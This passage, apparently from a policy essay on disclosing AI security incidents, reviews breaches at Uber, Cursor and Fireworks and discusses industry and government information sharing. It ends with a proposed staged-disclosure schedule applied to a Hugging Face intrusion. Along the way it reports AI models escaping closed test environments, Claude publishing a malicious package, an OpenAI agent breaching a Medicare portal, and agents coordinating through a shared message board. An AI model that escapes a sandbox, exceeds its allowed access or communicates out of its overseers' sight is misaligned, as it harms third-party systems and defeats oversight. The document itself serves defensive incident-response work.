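Uber took longer than Notion. It cut its connections with Fireworks on 9 October and found on 13 October that the intruder had reached personal information, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Its notices were dated four weeks later. Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026) gives the total as 149,346 people, whose data included dates of birth and images of driving licences. Identity thieves need these details, and earlier notice would have let people watch their accounts, though working out whom to contact takes time.

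Uber's notice also left out the supplier's name, which journalists then reported. Fireworks had already published its own bulletin, so the omission protected nobody from attackers and made Uber's notice harder for readers to connect with Notion's and Cursor's.

### Suppliers and their other clients

Cursor's case shows why a developer should also contact companies that can act on its customers' behalf. *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the intruder used a key held by Fireworks to copy records of programming sessions. A few of these records contained passwords and keys that Cursor had failed to remove, and these helped the intruder reach some of Cursor's internal tools. On 29 October, the intruder used another stolen credential to plant a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace where Cursor's users download add-ons. The copy stayed there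 for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

Cursor sent its customers' administrators lists of the specific keys to replace. It also asked the services that had issued those keys to cancel them, which they can do even if the customer is asleep or ignores the email. Cursor worked with the hosting company to shut down the attacker's server. Cursor's *Security notice* listed indicators of compromise for the public and explained how to check and clean a computer. This information was safe to publish at once because Cursor had already removed the extension.

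Companies with similar products need indicators too. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed incidents in October. They later added three more, none of which had shared any indicators or techniques when the list was updated. Other platforms therefore knew that someone was attacking companies like theirs, but could learn little from those three about what to look for.

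A different problem arises when one supplier's mistake affects several AI developers, as happened with Irregular, a firm that tests how well AI models can hack. By early August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all confirmed that their models had compromised real systems during tests involving Irregular. The models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be closed. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

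Irregular's spokesperson described all of this as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked whether other clients had experienced it. The spokesperson said the investigation was still going on and declined to give further details, adding only that there were "no current open issues".

Irregular's other clients needed to know what was wrong with the test environment and when Irregular had used it. They could then search their own records for models that had reached the internet, as Anthropic did. They did not need to know which other developers were involved.

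A supplier may have good reasons not to tell the public how many other clients were affected. Its contracts may require confidentiality, and few companies buy this kind of test, so disclosing even one more client would lead people to guess which it was. Even a truthful "none" can cause trouble later, because refusing to answer the next time would look like an admission. But Irregular could have stated, without naming anyone, whether it had told every client that used the faulty environment. It may have told them privately, but this is unclear from Martin's article. The owners of any other systems that the models attacked would depend on Irregular or its clients to contact them.

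*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which three people from Irregular helped write, argues for more sharing of this kind. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects, placing information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that Irregular helped design the research and could profit from some of the recommendations, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The ranking is evidence that people in the field want better sharing, but Irregular's refusal illustrates how hard it can be for a company to share when its own work has gone wrong.

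### Rival developers

Other AI developers can use technical details that would mean little to most customers. If Alder AI, the fictional developer, bans a group of accounts for trying to copy its model, the same people may open accounts with a competitor that afternoon. The competitor could stop them sooner if it knew what pattern of questions to look for.

AI developers share information about attacks with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities in models and ways to exploit them, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could endanger the public. The third kind goes beyond ordinary cybersecurity sharing, since a dangerous capability is not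 a flaw or an attack. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the agreement works. Companies that don't belong to the Forum don't automatically receive the information.

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models by distillation. Each company sees only the questions sent to its own models, so a campaign that spreads its questions across all three may look normal to each. But Bloomberg also reported that the companies were unsure how much they could share without breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

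In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share "cyber threat indicators" for security purposes and follow the Act's rules. They must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act defines indicators broadly, to include network addresses, an attacker's techniques, and the flaws used.

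The protection fits some AI incidents poorly. The Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. A distillation campaign that uses thousands of fraudulent accounts may go further than that, but a company that openly asks a model too many questions might not. Reports about a model's unexpected abilities or how training made its agents misbehave may also fall outside the definition unless they describe a security threat.

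The Act is also temporary. Congress let it expire at the end of September 2025, revived it in November, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A company's lawyers therefore have to check whether the protection is in force before approving an exchange, which is a problem when a day's delay matters. A permanent law that explicitly covered attacks on AI models would give companies one less reason to hesitate.

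In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also called for a broader channel, an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Other industries, such as banking, have long used similar centers to collect warnings from members and pass them on, often without naming the company that was attacked. An AI center could include cloud providers and companies like Fireworks as well as the largest developers. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed dedicated incident-sharing channels among the things the field needed to build.

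A center needs reports that its members can compare. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws or incidents in AI. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most had a field only for the model's name or left further details to an open text box, although developers said they also needed the version, the product used to access it, and the location. Organisations that received reports did not pass them on by default. A researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models had to work out whom to tell and fill in a separate form for each.

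Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built a common form called FLARE-AI. It has only six required fields and asks further questions depending on the answers. The person reporting can send the result to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, or download it and decide later where to send it. The form accepts incidents as well as flaws, so a developer could use it to report an attack on its own systems, though its designers intended it mainly for outside researchers.

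The form saves the most work when a flaw affects many models, which is also when sending it widely is most dangerous. If Alder discovered wording that made ten companies' models misbehave, it could warn all ten with one report, but it should be more careful about sending the exact wording to a database that publishes what it receives.

### Governments

A government may be the victim of an attack, the regulator of the company responsible, or the organisation best able to warn other victims. It needs different details in each role, and a report to one of its agencies may not reach the others.

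In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November. As a victim, the government needed much the same information as Notion's customers: when the agent got in, what it reached and whether OpenAI still held any of the data.

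The long gap does not by itself show that OpenAI hid the breach. The company had missed other misbehaviour by its agents at the time, and may have found this case only when it searched old records. It should be judged by how long it waited after it knew. Whenever it found out, the delay could have made the incident harder to investigate. An agency that keeps access logs for 60 days would have deleted all of June's by September and would have to rely on OpenAI's records.

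If a developer discovers that its agent has entered a public system, it should first tell the people who run that system. They can preserve the logs, fix the vulnerability, and decide whether patients need a warning, which the developer cannot judge without knowing what the data mean. The developer should tell a national cybersecurity agency at the same time, because the agent may have used the same method on other public systems. It does not need to explain why the agent did it before telling either of them.

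Developers can also give governments too much detail. As opponents of Europe's central store of unfixed flaws warned, each extra agency that holds an exploit could lose or misuse it. An agency can usually protect its systems if it knows which program is affected, how to detect the attack and what temporary precautions to take. It needs the exploit only if it must test a system that the maker cannot test for it.

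### The public

A company should send the most urgent warnings before the public hears about an attack. People who were not affected mainly want to know how serious it was and whether they can believe the company.

Anthropic faced this task in October 2026, after outside researchers had reached some of its internal systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary that relies on a single source, gives the main points of the company's response but little detail. The researchers, from the security start-up Cathedral, used an AI agent to find a way in within 12 hours. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including internal messages and details of pay and job offers. Anthropic said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

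Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not fully following the rules of its bug bounty programme.

Anthropic's response was more open than OpenAI's response to the 2023 break-in at its staff forum, although neither case involved customer data. The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, because Anthropic had to consider that Cathedral could publicise what it had done, whereas OpenAI's intruder had given the company no such reason to disclose the break-in.

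Anthropic's statement also described the limits of the damage more firmly than Fireworks' first bulletin did. Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached certain data, but a month later it had such evidence. Saying that outsiders did not reach something is a stronger claim, and a company can support it only if its records would have shown the access. The company can help readers judge the claim, without telling attackers how to get in, by explaining whether its logs are complete, who checked them, and which systems are still under investigation.

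Public statements also shape what affected people think has happened to them. In a case like Anthropic's, those people include employees and job applicants. A reassuring headline about customers and model weights could leave them thinking nobody had touched their data, so the company should contact them before it speaks to the press, or at the same time.

### How restricted sharing leaks

Giving sensitive details only to trusted recipients reduces the number of people who can misuse them, but one untrustworthy recipient may be enough to leak them. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a detail, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. In practice, some recipients are more likely to leak than others, so leaving out the few riskiest may help more than shortening the list at random.

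Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given security companies details of flaws before Microsoft releases the patches. The companies use the time to prepare detection rules, so their customers have some protection on the day attackers can start studying the patch. Microsoft's experience also shows how difficult it is to know whether these details have leaked.

In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They compromised the systems of more than 400 organisations. Microsoft released its first patches on 8 July, but researchers traced the earliest attacks to 7 July. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told The Register that members of Microsoft's program had received information on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought a leak from the program was the most likely explanation.

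Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating this possibility. The timing is suspicious but does not prove a leak. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so others knew it was vulnerable, and the attackers could have found the flaws themselves. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China for some of the attacks. Several Chinese companies belonged to the program, and critics feared that details of Microsoft's flaws could reach state hackers through them, as they might through China's 48-hour reporting rule.

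In August 2025, Microsoft stopped giving demonstration exploits to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Those members would instead receive a written description when the patch came out. Microsoft declined to discuss the state of its investigation. The change made sense even without proof of a leak, because a description released with the patch gives a dishonest member no head start. However, customers of the honest companies among those members now get protection later.

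An earlier warning came in 2012, when Microsoft expelled a Chinese firewall company, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after a demonstration exploit for a Windows flaw appeared online. By then the exploit was public, and expelling the company could not reverse that.

AI developers can apply these lessons to their own exchanges. They can send a detection rule instead of the exploit, give each recipient a slightly different copy to trace leaks, and release the most dangerous details only shortly before a fix. They should also be ready to publish a warning and temporary precautions the same day an exploit leaks, because attackers will have it while most defenders do not.

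### A schedule for staged disclosure

The table below suggests when to release each kind of detail to each recipient. It is an inference from the evidence and cases above, not an established standard, and nobody has tested it. Each cell gives the event that should prompt release. "Affected people" includes organisations that a developer's own agents have attacked. "Exploit" includes malicious files and the triggers for poisoned models. "Data vector" means a description of how the data carried the attack.

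| Detail | Affected people | Suppliers and their other clients | Other developers | Governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Evidence that the intruder reached their data or systems | Evidence that the attack involved their product or service | Evidence that the same attack could reach them | The incident meets a legal threshold or reaches a public system | Affected people have had a warning, or the developer cannot contact them individually |
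| Indicators | The first warning goes out | A trace leads to their service | The developer has removed bystanders' details | The first report goes out | The intruder has lost access |
| Data vector | They may hold the same data | They may have supplied or processed the data | The developer has confirmed how the data caused harm | Other public systems may use the data | The developer has closed the route, and others at risk have had time to respond |
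| Tooling, in outline | They need it to understand their own logs | One of their tools failed or took part | The intruder has lost access | Officials need it to investigate or to warn others | The intruder has lost access, and the outline adds little to public knowledge |
| Model identity | The provider confirms it | The developer suspects a provider's model, and asks that provider | The provider confirms it | The developer has a well-founded suspicion, and labels it as one | The provider confirms it, and the victim knows |
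| Exploit | A fix exists, and they need to test it | The developer finds it, and tells the maker of the flawed product | They need it to test their defences, and can keep it secret | They must test a system that the maker cannot test for them | Nearly all users have installed a fix |

If a developer's own agents are the intruders, they lose access when the developer stops them. Applied to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the schedule gives these results:

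| Detail and recipient | When the trigger occurred | When the recipient heard |
|---|---|---|
| The first Artifactory flaw, to JFrog | 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found signs of the takeover | 6 July |
| Impact, to Hugging Face's users | By 16 July | 16 July |
| The name of OpenAI's server, to OpenAI | When Hugging Face found it, by 20 July | 20 July |
| Traces of the agents, to the public | 13 July, when Hugging Face removed them | 27 July, with some addresses left out |
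| OpenAI's models as the attackers, to the public | 20 July, when the two companies compared findings | 21 July |
| The agents' message board, to other developers | 20 July, when OpenAI stopped the tests | 5 August, at a public talk |
| Working exploits, to the public | Not while customers were still upgrading | Both companies withheld them |

The companies came close to the schedule in several respects. OpenAI told both JFrog and the public within a day of the trigger, and Hugging Face promised in its first notice to directly contact anyone affected. Neither company needed to know the agents' motive before taking these steps.

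The schedule would have helped other developers most, since they learned about the message board only 16 days after OpenAI stopped the tests. OpenAI could have told them in a few sentences to check whether their agents could write to any storage that other agents could read. By 29 July, OpenAI was working with the security company CrowdStrike and had arranged the outside assessment of the agents' behaviour, but other developers did not need the results of either to act on the warning.

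The schedule would also have called for a warning to other developers after the late May observations, but only if OpenAI had recognised those observations as evidence of a shared risk.

Hugging Face could have helped other possible victims by publishing the traces that did not identify bystanders, on 13 July or at least with its notice on 16 July. Many of the agents' addresses were single-use, so blocking a list of them would not have stopped much. The list might still have helped the owners of the four accounts on other services find the intrusion before OpenAI announced on 28 July that it would notify them.

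A weakness of this schedule is that the developer controls many of the trigger events. It can delay disclosure indefinitely by putting off confirming how an attack worked or by insisting that its investigation is unfinished. Project Zero solved a similar problem with software vendors by setting a disclosure date in advance. An AI developer could do the same by promising an update within, say, 30 days of the first notice, including a list of what it still does not know. If OpenAI had made that promise on 21 July, it would have had until 20 August to publish the dates of its first alerts or explain why it was withholding them.
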